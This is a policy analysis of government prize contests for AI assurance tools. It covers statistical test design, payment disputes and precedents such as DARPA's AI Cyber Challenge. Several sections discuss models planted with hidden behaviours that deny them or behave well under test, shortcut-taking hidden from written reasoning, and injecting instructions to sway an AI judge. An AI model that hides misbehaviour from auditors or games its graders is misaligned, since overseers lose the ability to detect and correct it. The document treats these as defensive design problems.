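6. The tool may question the model and examine its weights and internal activity, but it may not see the training data or the model as it was before fine-tuning. It may use up to £50 of computing per model.
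7. The testers train the planted models to deny the behaviour. At least half of these models must behave well whenever they see signs of a test.
8. The offer ends after 18 months. The testers use base models released in the previous 12 months, and no team sees the test models before scoring.

The clean models also need fine-tuning because otherwise a tool could pass by detecting that someone had altered a model. The tool can submit only one description because with 20 it could cover most of the likely behaviours.

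The separate limit for each training method matters because some planted behaviours are easier to find than others. In *AuditBench*, models that learned a behaviour from artificial documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool catches 98% of the models trained on documents and 70% of those trained on demonstrations. It would catch 92% overall if four-fifths of the test models had learned from documents, but only 84% if half had. Under the specimen's rule, a tool that caught only 80% in one group would have about a 2.5% chance of meeting the limit for that group.

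Testers would also have to confirm that each planted model really misbehaves, since mistakes are easy to make. For example, UK AISI found that one of its cyber evaluations was impossible to solve because staff had misconfigured it.

### How many models the test needs

A test might at first seem to need far fewer than 800 models. Suppose DSIT wants 95% confidence that a tool catches at least 90% of planted behaviours. It could require 29 detections in 29 trials. A tool that catches exactly 90% would have a 0.9²⁹ = 4.7% chance of passing, and worse tools would have a lower chance. With 28 trials, the chance would be 5.2%, slightly above the 5% limit.

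DSIT could allow one miss if it used 46 trials. The chance that a tool that succeeds 90% of the time misses at most once is 0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or 4.8%.

These tests use few trials, but they reject many good tools. A tool that catches 95% of planted behaviours, well above what DSIT asked for, has only a 23% chance of passing the 29-trial test, so the team that built it would probably not be paid.

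The small tests also become unreliable when many teams enter. If 20 teams independently submit tools that catch exactly 90%, each has a 4.7% chance of passing 29 trials. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.047)²⁰, or 62%. One team could get the same advantage by entering 20 slightly different tools. The table compares larger tests.

| Detections required | Chance that a 95% tool passes | Chance that a 99% tool passes | Chance that at least one of twenty 90% tools passes |
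|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | 23% | 75% | 62% |
| 45 of 46 | 32% | 92% | 63% |
| 188 of 200 | 80% | Almost 100% | 48% |
| 377 of 400 | 79% | Almost 100% | 3% |

With 200 models, a 95% tool would probably pass, but there would be a 48% chance of paying for one of twenty 90% tools. Using 400 models and a stricter pass mark reduces that chance to 3%.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that a tool raises false alarms on at most 5% of clean models, testers need to run it on 59 clean models and get no alarms, because a tool with a 5% false-alarm rate would do that only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). A tool with a 1% false-alarm rate would fail that test 45% of the time. With 400 clean models and up to 8 alarms allowed, it would fail only 2% of the time.

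A tool that caught 95% of planted behaviours and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would have a 12% chance of passing both small tests and a 78% chance of passing the larger test in the specimen. DSIT's prize has to be large enough to make up for the risk of failing. Ignoring the cost of capital, a team that had no rivals and was sure it could build such a tool would need a prize of about eight times its costs to break even on average with the small tests, but only about 1.3 times its costs with the larger one.

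The larger test costs more to prepare. If each model cost £2,000 to train and check (an invented figure), 800 models would cost £1.6 million. Running one entry could take another £40,000 of computing. That would be too much for a £500,000 prize, and DSIT might do better to use a smaller test and accept a weaker guarantee.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers planted only 40 different behaviours, each in ten models. A tool that could find a behaviour in one model would usually find it in all ten, so the 400 trials would provide much less information than 400 independent ones. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models per behaviour and ρ measures how similar their results are. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, 400 trials provide about as much information as 73 independent trials. The specimen therefore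 requires 400 different behaviours, though inventing that many would be hard work.

*AuditBench* has 56 models, which would be enough for the 46-trial test if their results were independent. But its developers have released the models, so teams could tune their tools on the answers. DSIT could offer these models for practice and build new ones for the test.

### A higher score without a better result

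A large, fair test can still measure the wrong thing. When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, a problem people often call Goodhart's law.

Suppose DSIT wanted models to stop taking shortcuts, and offered a prize for halving the number of shortcuts that a model mentions in its written reasoning. A team might train the model by penalising it for every shortcut it mentioned. To use invented numbers, the model might take shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks before this training and mention 30 of them, then take shortcuts in 45 tasks afterwards and mention only 10. The team would win the prize even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

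The trigger would have to measure what the model did, for instance by checking whether it had altered the files used to grade it. Even then, a model might find a shortcut the testers had not thought of.

*AuditBench* found that some tools did well in stand-alone tests but did not help an AI agent find more hidden behaviours. The agent did best with tools that only question the model, although tools that examine its internals sometimes helped. A prize for the best stand-alone score might go to a tool that makes no difference to an audit. The specimen avoids this by scoring the final description of the behaviour, however the entrant produces it.

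A different problem is that when a model recognises a test and behaves well, the tester can't easily tell whether it would do the same in ordinary use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean that the model behaved differently as a result.

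When a model nearly always suspects it is being tested, it is hard to compare how it behaves with and without that suspicion. In 1,000 test cases, it would be unsuspicious in only about 40. If it misbehaved in two of those 40, its true rate of misbehaviour when unsuspicious could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%.

Suppose DSIT offered a prize for a training method that reduced harmful actions in a standard test by 90%. A team might unintentionally win with a method that mainly taught the model to recognise the test. DSIT could reduce this risk by basing test cases on records of real use and changing them often, but reducing it is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

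The planted-behaviour specimen deals with test awareness by making it part of the task. Half of the planted models behave well when they detect signs of a test, so a tool that uses only obvious test questions would miss many of them.

### Planted problems and natural ones

Researchers plant problems so that they know what there is to find. UK AISI did this in 2025 with an auditing game, in which one team hides something in a model and another looks for it. UK AISI used the game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms.

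Passing the specimen test would show that a tool can find many kinds of behaviour that people planted in recent models by known methods, while wrongly flagging few clean models. That would be useful evidence, especially about whether the tool could detect something that a rogue employee or an outside attacker planted in a similar way.

It would be weaker evidence about problems that arise by accident in ordinary training. Testers plant behaviours they can describe in a sentence or two, usually with brief extra training at the end. A natural problem might develop gradually, affect many parts of the model's behaviour, and have no short description. It could also be easier to find than a planted one, since nobody would have trained the model to hide it. *AuditBench* found large differences even between planting methods, so DSIT shouldn't assume that a detection rate for planted behaviours also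 applies to natural ones.

The difference matters when an auditor reports that a model is clean. Suppose 1% of commercial models have a serious hidden problem, and the tool raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. If it catches 95% of natural problems, a clean result reduces the chance of a problem from 1% to 0.05%. If it catches only half, the chance falls only to 0.5%. Alarms would need a second look in either case, because about half would be false at 95% detection and about two-thirds at 50%.

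DSIT could hold back part of the prize until the tool found a natural problem that independent researchers confirmed. It could also test the tool on models in which developers had already found problems, provided the developers had kept the details secret, but there may be few such models. If DSIT obtained ten and the tool caught the problem in all of them, DSIT could be 95% confident only that the tool would catch at least 74% of similar cases. People would also have found those ten problems without the tool, so the result might not hold for problems that are harder to find.

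## Testing entries and deciding who is paid

Even with a clear trigger, people can still argue about payment, because someone has to build the test, run it and interpret the result. Suppose a start-up has built a tool for the planted-behaviour contest, which has a £10 million prize. To win, the tool must catch at least 377 of 400 planted behaviours and wrongly flag no more than 8 of 400 clean models.

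In July 2026, the Prime Minister decided to divide DSIT's work among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026), so DSIT would no longer run the prize. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is a likely candidate to run it, since the launch programme for NPL's measurement centre lists a deputy director from that department who leads on policy for growing the AI sector.

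### From registration to payment

When the start-up registers, the department has to find out who is really entering. A company could enter the same tool through three subsidiaries, or hire someone who helped design the test. The rules can require teams to name their owners, funders and advisers, count companies under common control as one team, and exclude anyone who has worked on the test. They should also bind the department, so that it cannot add obligations after teams have registered. The department will still need to correct mistakes in the rules, and an independent referee could approve those changes.

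The start-up then hands over its software in a form that the testers can run without help. If the tool could connect to the internet during the test, its developers could answer some of the questions themselves. DARPA prevented this in its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven computer systems competed to find and repair software flaws. It built a separate network with no internet connection, and the teams could only watch (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021, *Federal Prize Competitions*).

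An assurance tool that is an AI agent running on a commercial model would be hard to test on a closed network. The department could ask the model's owner to install a copy on the network. If the owner refused, the start-up would have to switch to a model that anyone can download, and its tool might do worse in the test than in ordinary use.

The main danger in a held-out test is a leak. The surest protection is to plant the behaviours after teams have submitted their tools, when a leak can no longer help them. But training and checking 800 models could take months. If the start-up's investors want a 20% annual return, a six-month delay reduces the value of the prize to them by almost 9%.

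Next, a group of testers tries to defeat the tool. They might train a model to behave well whenever it receives the kind of question the tool asks. With unlimited time they could probably defeat any detector, and nobody would be paid. The trigger therefore has to limit the attack, for example to six weeks and £100,000 of computing, and specify how many successful attacks are allowed. An attack should count only if the altered model still misbehaves. Otherwise the testers could defeat the tool by removing the behaviour it was supposed to find.

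If the start-up passes, a second laboratory should check the result in case the first made a mistake. It could run the same software on 100 models with newly planted behaviours and allow up to 10 misses. A tool that catches 95% of behaviours would pass about 99% of the time, and one that catches 80% would pass less than 1%. The check would cost £200,000 at £2,000 a model, which seems reasonable before a £10 million payout.

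A trial in ordinary use is a harder test. Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) describes one for the Longitude Prize, which offered £8 million for a device that could determine within an hour whether a patient's infection was bacterial or viral. The organisers paid in 2024, after extensive trials in NHS doctors' surgeries. The equivalent for the start-up would be a trial by working auditors, to see whether they could use the tool without its inventors' help.

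The official who makes the decision should only have to judge whether the results meet the trigger. The rules should set out in advance what happens if two teams pass in the same round. Each team should receive its scores and the reasons in writing, and should be able to appeal to people who took no part in the test.

An appeal should deal with errors, not with whether the pass mark was too high. Suppose a start-up's tool catches 376 behaviours, one short of the pass mark, and the start-up shows that three of the models the tool missed never misbehaved. The fair remedy is to replace those three models and run the tool on the new ones. The department should not pay anyone until the time for appeals has passed, because a start-up may use the money to repay its investors at once. A fixed payment date after that would make it harder for the department to delay payment.

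### Automatic scoring and expert judges

An automatic score is quick and applies the same standard to every team. Teams can also test themselves before entering to estimate their chance of winning. But the score may leave out something important. DARPA's referees scored each system on the flaws it could prove, the security of its own software, and whether that software kept running. They deducted points for repairs that interrupted the service. Without that penalty, a system could have protected a program by switching it off.

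The planted-behaviour test is only partly automatic, because a judge has to match the tool's description to one of 20 possible behaviours. An AI model could judge hundreds of descriptions in minutes, but a team might fool it. The tool could write descriptions vague enough to fit several behaviours, or include text that instructs the AI judge to choose a particular answer. People could check a random sample of the AI's decisions, and all of them when a tool scores close to the pass mark.

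Experts have to judge some qualities, such as whether a tool's report would help an auditor decide what to investigate. They can also recognise a trick that the scoring missed. But they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree, as researchers did when they first compared proposals for Anthropic's benchmark. A team that cannot predict the judges' decisions will want a larger prize to make up for the uncertainty. Delaney suggests that more advanced AI may eventually help evaluate entries, which would make judging cheaper but not necessarily more predictable.

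The department could qualify entries by score and let experts disqualify an entry only for reasons listed in the rules, such as cheating. If it also wants experts to award marks, it should publish the minimum mark before anyone enters.

### The dispute over XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion

XPRIZE, an American non-profit that runs large prize contests, launched Feed the Next Billion in December 2020. The title sponsor was ASPIRE, part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. According to XPRIZE's *FAQ*, a winning team had to make several consistent cuts of imitation chicken breast or fish fillet, each weighing 85–115 grams. The cuts had to replicate the real product's sensory properties, structure, versatility and nutrition, and have a lower environmental footprint.

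The contest offered $15 million in total. The top three teams would receive $7 million, $2 million and $1 million. Another $2 million was for the cheapest animal-free growth medium, the liquid in which companies grow meat cells, and $3 million was for semi-finalists and finalists. XPRIZE (2021) invited public comments on the first version of the guidelines and released a revised version in February 2021.

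The first dispute concerned the sponsor's rights over the entrants' businesses. Watson (2023) reported in *Multiple semi-finalists ‘regretfully’ withdraw from XPRIZE competition following mid-contest rule change* that the semi-finalists learned of a proposed rule in summer 2022. Whenever a team received an offer of investment, the sponsor, ASPIRE, would have 90 days to make its own offer first. One company said that the rule also covered commercial licences. The company earned its income from licensing, so it would have had to involve ASPIRE every time it found a potential customer.

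Some teams left immediately. XPRIZE narrowed the rule, but several semi-finalists, including Eat Just and Wildtype, wrote in September 2022 that the new version still gave the sponsor first refusal over investments, acquisitions and exclusive licences. In January 2023, an industry source told Watson that XPRIZE would make no further changes. By then 20 of the 31 semi-finalists remained, though some of the 11 that left may have done so for reasons unrelated to the rule. One contestant later said that the companies able to accept the rule were typically much smaller.

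Six teams reached the final in Abu Dhabi in July 2024. Combs (2024), in *XPrize plant-based fish and cell-based chicken competition ends without a winner*, reported that the judges included food scientists, chefs, environmental scientists and business experts. They assessed how the products tasted, smelled and cooked, as well as their structure and environmental footprint. XPRIZE's *Food + Water + Waste* describes blind taste tests against real chicken and fish.

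In late September, XPRIZE's chief legal officer emailed the finalists that there would be no grand prize. XPRIZE announced the decision publicly on 11 October in *UPDATE ON FTNB* (2024). It had paid out $3 million at earlier stages but withheld the $10 million for the top three teams. The statement doesn't mention the $2 million for a growth medium.

AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand* reports that four finalists issued a joint statement saying that, under the rules, the three highest-scoring entries would win if they met all the pass/fail criteria. One contestant said every team had passed all of these tests. Kantha Shelke, a food scientist and one of the judges, replied that no team had reached the minimum scores. A contestant answered that the published guidelines contained no minimum. XPRIZE said it had clearly told teams that awards were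 not guaranteed, and its rules gave the judges "sole and absolute discretion" to declare no winner.

Shelke and the finalists could both be right about the results, because a product could pass every pass/fail test and still fall below a minimum on the scorecard. The finalists thought they were competing for a relative prize with a qualifying round, but the judges treated it as an absolute prize.

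The published rules do not settle which reading was correct. The *FAQ* promised $7 million for the best solution "that meets or exceeds the requirements" and left second and third place to the judges' discretion, which supports XPRIZE's reading. But a requirement to "replicate" chicken doesn't specify how close the match must be. AgFunderNews reports that the judging criteria called for products that "closely mimic" the real thing, and one source claimed the judges had demanded a perfect match. XPRIZE does not appear to have published any scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the teams came.

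The rule change, the withdrawals and the unpaid prize are well documented. The minimum scores covered nutrition and environmental footprint, which laboratories can measure, as well as taste, so it is too simple to say, as some people do, that the contestants passed an objective test and then failed a subjective one. An anonymous source speculated that the sponsor had lost interest because none of the products looked like a good investment, but there is no public evidence for this, and XPRIZE says the judging panel was independent.

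The finalists' complaints about cost are easier to accept. One said that all the teams had spent much more than XPRIZE gave them, and that many had developed a product for the judges instead of one they could sell. Matching the protein in real meat, for example, could make the product taste worse. Two contestants said they would not have entered if they had known how the contest would end.

XPRIZE could have avoided much of the argument by publishing a minimum in advance, such as a rating from blind tasters at least 90% as high as real chicken's. The dispute over the sponsor is also relevant to the British proposal, which was intended to attract investors to help pay for the prizes. Investors who contribute should get no special rights over the companies that enter.

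### Access to models and confidential data

The testers can plant behaviours in models that anyone can download, so the start-up doesn't need an AI company's permission to enter. But the department also wants to know whether the tool works on the most advanced models, which only a few companies have and may refuse to share. The UK government says firms withhold information from auditors because of confidentiality, because they put commercial work first, or because they don't realise how risky their systems are.

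One solution is for the AI company to put a copy of its model on a secure computer. The testers would run the start-up's tool there, and only the results would leave the computer. The company should not see the tool's code, because it might be developing a rival tool, and the start-up should not see the model's weights. Both would have to trust whoever ran the computer.

The department should sign agreements with AI companies before it announces the prize, because AISI cannot compel them to take part. Companies that sign might still withhold their models if another government asked them to, as the White House did in autumn 2026. The rules should name a substitute test, so that a team doesn't lose the prize because a company withdraws its model.

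Access can also be a reward for doing well in the early rounds. In the Open Up Challenge, a British contest for new banking services, Challenge Works and its partners gave finalists a protected dataset that included many anonymised transactions. More than 80% of the participating teams said the contest and the data helped them bring products to market faster. Restricting access to finalists also meant fewer people handled the data.

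Testers do not need real patient records to judge entries for the prize for proving that a model's training data contained no patient records. They can invent 10,000 patients, add some of their records to the training data, and check whether a developer can still produce a valid proof. The department would need real records only if it wanted to know how well the matching rule worked on notes as doctors actually write them.

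### Conflicts of interest and repeated entries

An AI company might want to supply test models and also enter a tool. Anthropic, for example, could enter the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built. If a company knew the right answers for half of the 400 planted models, it could win with a tool that caught only 177 of the other 200, or 88.5%.

The testers should therefore plant the behaviours themselves and keep them secret from the companies that supply the models. This removes only part of the advantage, because a company knows its own models better than its rivals do. It might also supply a model with an unusual design that only its own tool can handle. A fairer rule would score the company's tool only on other companies' models, with the same number of models and the same pass mark as everyone else.

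AI agents make repeated entries a bigger problem because they can cheaply produce hundreds of slightly different tools. If 500 entries each had a true detection rate of exactly 90%, and their results were independent, there would be a 57% chance that at least one caught 377 or more of the 400 behaviours. Testing all 500, at up to £40,000 of computing each, could also cost as much as £20 million, twice the prize.

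The department could limit each team to one entry per round and test each entry on 40 models in a cheap first round. At £50 a model, screening 500 entries would cost £1 million. A person or company should be legally responsible for each entry, but there is no reason to exclude tools that AI agents helped to build. A small refundable deposit would discourage careless entries without excluding many start-ups.

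Each round should use new models. Otherwise a team could program its tool to change its answer on one model, enter again, and learn from the score which answer was right.

### Who could run the test in Britain

AISI is the obvious choice to build the test. It has already run an auditing game, and its staff know how models behave when a situation looks like a test. But it depends on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models, so it could be reluctant to fail a tool that one of them entered. It has also given grants to researchers who might enter.

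AISI is also close to ministers. Its Vice-Chair, Jade Leung, advises the AI Taskforce, the unit that supports the government's overall AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A losing team might suspect that the result was chosen to suit the government, although Leung's role is not evidence of bias. AISI's testers should have the right to publish their results without a minister's approval, and staff who handled an entrant's grant should not take part in the testing.

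NPL's strength is different: it measures things and estimates how uncertain the measurements are. It already tests how well police facial recognition works for different demographic groups. NPL describes its new Centre for AI Measurement as an "independent national resource", but the centre's contract with DSIT requires it to help companies develop, validate and verify assurance products. NPL might therefore help a company build a tool and later have to decide whether that tool deserved £10 million.

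The best arrangement may be for AISI to build the test and attack the tools, and for NPL to repeat the test on the winner. NPL staff who had advised any entrant could not take part. People from outside both organisations would hear appeals.

A private laboratory could eventually replace one of them. UKAS, the national accreditation service, checks whether testing organisations are competent, impartial and consistent. But in September 2025 the UK government judged that the assurance market was not yet mature enough to benefit fully from accreditation.

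### Ownership and later use

The team should normally keep ownership of its tool, because investors are unlikely to support a company that must give away its main asset. But the department would benefit little from its spending if the winner never released the tool, or sold it to an AI company that used it only internally. To reduce this risk, the rules can attach conditions to the payment.

| Condition | What the public gets | Main drawback |
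|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can use, check and improve the tool | The team loses most of its sales and wants a larger prize |
| Free licence for public bodies | AISI and regulators can use the tool without paying again | Private auditors still have to buy it |
| Licence for any qualified auditor at a capped price | No single auditor can keep the tool to itself | If the cap is too low, the team has little reason to maintain the tool |
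| Share of the prize held back until deployment | The team has a reason to make the tool practical | The team waits longer and may lose money for reasons it can't control |

These conditions require a larger prize. If the start-up expected £3 million in profit from sales, the department would have to add about £3 million to make open release equally attractive. The conditions should continue to apply if someone buys the company, and they have to be in the rules from the start because investors will take them into account.

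Holding back part of the prize is cheaper but can be unfair. Suppose the department withheld £2 million of the £10 million until auditors had used the tool on ten commercial models. If the start-up expected this to take two years, with a 70% chance of success, and had a 20% cost of capital, that £2 million would be worth only about £970,000 to it on the day it won. The whole prize would have to rise to about £11.1 million to compensate.

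The start-up might also fail to collect the £2 million because AI companies refuse to give auditors access. A better condition would depend on things the team can do, such as training three auditing firms to use the tool and fixing faults in it for two years.

The department could also become a customer. After a system called Mayhem won the $2 million first prize in DARPA's contest, the US Department of Defense awarded Mayhem's developers an $8 million contract to turn it into a product. In 2020 the department awarded another $45 million to install Mayhem on several military networks. Crawford and Wulkan recommend planning the route from contest to purchase in advance, because ordinary procurement can delay a promising entry.

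### Whether to publish a winning tool

Publishing a tool based on cryptographic proofs is usually safe, because a well-designed proof system remains secure even when everyone knows how it works. Publication also lets outside experts look for mistakes.

A dishonest developer could run a tool that detects hidden behaviour on many versions of a model, then release a bad one that the tool missed. If the tool caught 95% of bad versions and its mistakes were independent between versions, a developer who made 20 bad versions would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that it missed. Versions of the same model would probably produce similar results, which would make this method less effective, but the developer could also train the model specifically to fool the tool.

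Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside researchers could not look for the tool's weaknesses, and a company that it wrongly flagged would struggle to challenge the result. The secret would also be hard to keep once dozens of auditors had copies.

For detection tools, the department could publish the general method and the test results but give the working software only to AISI and approved auditors. AISI and the auditors would run it on their own computers and limit how many versions of a model a developer could submit. Independent researchers could examine the code under a confidentiality agreement, and the team could release it once a better tool replaced it.

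## Contests already held for AI assurance tools

DARPA chose to make the tools from its most recent security contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, available for anyone to use. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that all seven finalists would release theirs. This is the largest and best-documented contest relevant to the British proposal. Other organisers have offered smaller sums for work on privacy, hidden behaviour and interpretability. Nearly all of them paid whoever did best, and few set a standard that entries had to reach.

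### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in ordinary software. The contest did not cover tools that check AI, but it is a useful precedent because the organisers planted most of the flaws themselves, as testers of an assurance tool might plant hidden behaviours in an AI system.

Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. DARPA (2024) announced $2 million for each of them after the semifinal in August 2024, and DARPA (2025) offered another $8.5 million for the final a year later. Of the combined $22.5 million, 62% went to teams before the final.

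Each finalist team also got $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model use for free, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), whose study *SoK* is based on the organisers' records and all seven teams' code. The security site CISO2CISO reports that four AI companies, including Anthropic and Google, each gave over $1 million in model credits. A start-up could therefore compete in the final without raising money for computing, though it still had to pay its engineers.

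The final lasted about 143 hours, and nobody could intervene once it began. The organisers set 48 scored tasks drawn from 24 real programs, with 63 planted flaws. A system could earn points in four ways.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists, for example by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's security alert is real | 0.5 to 1 |
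| A bundle that links the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save. A patch earns more points than a proof because the developer still has to fix the flaw after receiving a proof. A wrong bundle loses points because it sends the developer looking in the wrong place.

For proofs, patches and verdicts, an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. The organisers then multiplied a team's total on each task by a factor that depended on its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report a 6% reduction for a team with 50% of its submissions right, 13% at 40%, and almost nothing at 90%. These figures fit the formula

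multiplier = 1 − (1 − a)⁴

where a is the share of correct submissions. Suppose a system proves a flaw at once (2 points) and patches it at the last minute (3 points). If half its submissions on that task are wrong, it keeps 4.7 of the 5 points. If three-quarters are wrong, it keeps 3.4. Teams could afford to guess a little, but not to flood the organisers with guesses.

DARPA had reason to be careful about scoring. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that after the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, one competitor simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that it would have come third. Under the new rules, such an entry would have scored zero.

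### Who won, and why

| Team | Final score | Points lost to inaccuracy | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | $1.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | None |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | None |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | None |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | None |

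Theori would have finished second without its accuracy penalty, so a few bursts of bad submissions cost it $1.5 million. Trail of Bits scored 219.4 points and won $3 million for finishing second, not for meeting a set standard of security.

The scores are a poor guide to which team had the best methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. One task, the network analysis program Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably disabled two strong systems. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and stopped working. Team Atlanta, the winner, wrote that the contest required extreme reliability as well as new ideas. Zhang did most of the research at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, but the finding is not especially flattering to that team.

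Zhang and colleagues then tried some basic tools on the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. A conventional fuzzer, which feeds a program varied inputs until something breaks, found 34. A simple AI repair agent patched 31, and a 2025 version of Claude Code patched 33. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system applying these basic methods reliably could have finished in the top three. That finding would suit a government that wanted a tool auditors could leave running overnight, though it might disappoint one that wanted a scientific breakthrough.

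The fourth-placed team was among the smallest, and AI had written more than 90% of its code. The team won nothing in the final but had already earned $2 million in the semifinal. This is one case, but it fits the view that AI agents let small teams attempt work that once needed a large staff.

### What the automatic checks missed

The finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, the news site MeriTalk reported in August 2025. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and submitted 11 viable patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

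Patches were harder to judge than proofs because a crash is easy to see, while a patch can stop the crash and still be wrong. In laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues, experts read the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simpler agent's. One patch to an image program stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Others limited an endless loop without correcting the mistake that caused it.

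*PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, notes that the contest's organisers avoided paying for such patches by checking them by hand after the final. Even for the two leading teams, between 16% and 21% of patches were wrong. An assurance prize that relied on automatic tests alone could end up paying for faulty work, and a few weeks of expert reading would cost little compared with a £10 million payout.

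DARPA also changed its scoring after the semifinal, where a team could earn points for a patch only if its own system had proved the flaw. That rule hurt teams that were good at repair but weak at detection. In the final, the organisers tested patches against every team's proofs. They also held three unscored practice rounds. If DARPA had fixed the rules in 2023 and paid all the prize money in one round, it could not have corrected the scoring problem.

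### Use of the released systems

CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for teams that could show their technology working in critical infrastructure. That is about 6% of the total, including the two main rounds. Representatives of the three winning teams told CyberScoop that they would put most of their winnings into further research or look for ways to sell their systems.

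By February 2026, adoption still faced practical obstacles. Zhang and colleagues explain that the finalists built systems for large cloud clusters, with hundreds of dollars to spend on each task, whereas a volunteer who maintains a free program may have one computer. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task cost about $152, which is modest for a company but a lot for a volunteer with dozens of bugs. Projects also need a way to connect the systems to their usual tools, and a follow-up project, OSS-CRS, has begun to provide one.

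The clearest use in 2026 is in research, where Zhang and colleagues took the fuzzer and the simple repair agent for their experiments from Team Atlanta's system. Publishing the code made that possible, but using it in experiments does far less than protecting hospitals would. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest include a track with limited computing power, and that organisers plan deployment with the people who maintain the software. Both would have been easier to write into the rules in 2023 than to arrange afterwards.

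### The UK–US privacy challenges

Britain has already helped run a prize close to the one that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed. In 2022 the British and American governments launched two contests in privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without seeing the sensitive parts. The UK government put the combined prize pool at $1.6 million (£1.3 million), about an eighth of the £10 million suggested for privacy-preserving model checks. NIST, the American standards institute, sponsored the American contest with the National Science Foundation, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, sponsored the British one.

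Entrants worked on federated learning. Suppose ten hospitals want to train one model to predict infections but cannot share patient records. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients and sends back only the changes to the model, which a central computer combines. The changes can still reveal something about individual patients, so entrants had to add further protection. They could work on predicting a person's risk of infection in a pandemic, detecting financial crime, or building a single system for both.

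The contest had three phases. Teams first wrote a paper setting out their plan. "Blue teams" then built their systems, as UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners* describes. In the last phase, separate "red teams" attacked the most promising systems to see whether they leaked private data.

The first phase attracted 76 entries, and the UK government announced 12 winning papers, which shared $157,000 (£138,000), about a tenth of the prize pool. The winners received an average of $13,000 each before anyone had to show a working system. Spread over all 76 entries, the money comes to about $2,000 a paper, so most teams presumably entered for other reasons, such as the later prizes, attention from two governments, or a publication on work they were already doing.

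The red teams had a contest of their own. Jacob (2023), in *Irish tech company Trūata wins first place*, reported that the winning red team received £40,000. Paying the attackers was a good idea because privacy is hard to test. A system that leaks nothing looks the same as one whose leaks nobody has found, and testers on a fixed fee have little reason to keep looking. A prize for model checks could likewise reserve part of the money for anyone who made a false proof pass.

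In other ways, the precedent is weaker than it looks. The governments chose the best papers they received, rather than promising a sum to whoever reached a stated level of privacy. Researchers had also worked on federated learning for years, whereas methods for proving that a developer did not train on certain records are newer and still far too slow for large models. So 76 entries for a share of £1.3 million do not mean that 76 teams would each spend £1 million on a model check.

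The White House (2023) announced the final winners at the second Summit for Democracy in March 2023. The summit gave the winners publicity, but the announcement does not show that a bank or hospital went on to use their systems. The sponsors had paid for designs, prototypes and attacks on prototypes. Adoption would have required a willing customer or a further payment that depended on use.

### Paying for evidence that models fail

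An assurance prize can also reward someone for finding a weakness instead of building a tool. In 2022, at a time when researchers generally expected language models to improve as they grew, the Inverse Scaling Prize was offered for tasks at which larger models did worse.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organisers' report on their contest, lists a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 each and up to ten third prizes of $5,000 each, for a maximum of $250,000. Entrants had to submit a set of test questions with answers, explain why the task mattered, and show how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it.

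The size of a prize depended on how strong and how important the result was. Strength can partly be measured, since anyone can plot a model's score against its size, but importance is a judgement. Being the best entry was not enough to win $100,000, because the organisers could keep the larger prizes if they thought no entry deserved them. Unusually, the contest was neither purely relative nor tied to a numerical threshold, and the judges decided what was good enough.

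The organisers held two rounds. They gave first-round entrants reviewers' comments and results on more models, so that they could improve their entries and enter again. A team could find out after a few weeks' work whether its idea was promising.

Some of the findings did not hold for larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported that on many of the prize's tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose again. The recovery was often partial, leaving the largest model close to chance. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling under the standard test, though worked examples or step-by-step reasoning could change the pattern. All of these models are now several generations old.

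A funder that pays for evidence of failure should therefore expect some of it to go out of date within months. Spending £10 million on such evidence would be hard to defend, but a $5,000 prize is tolerable, especially as the questions remain useful for testing later models.

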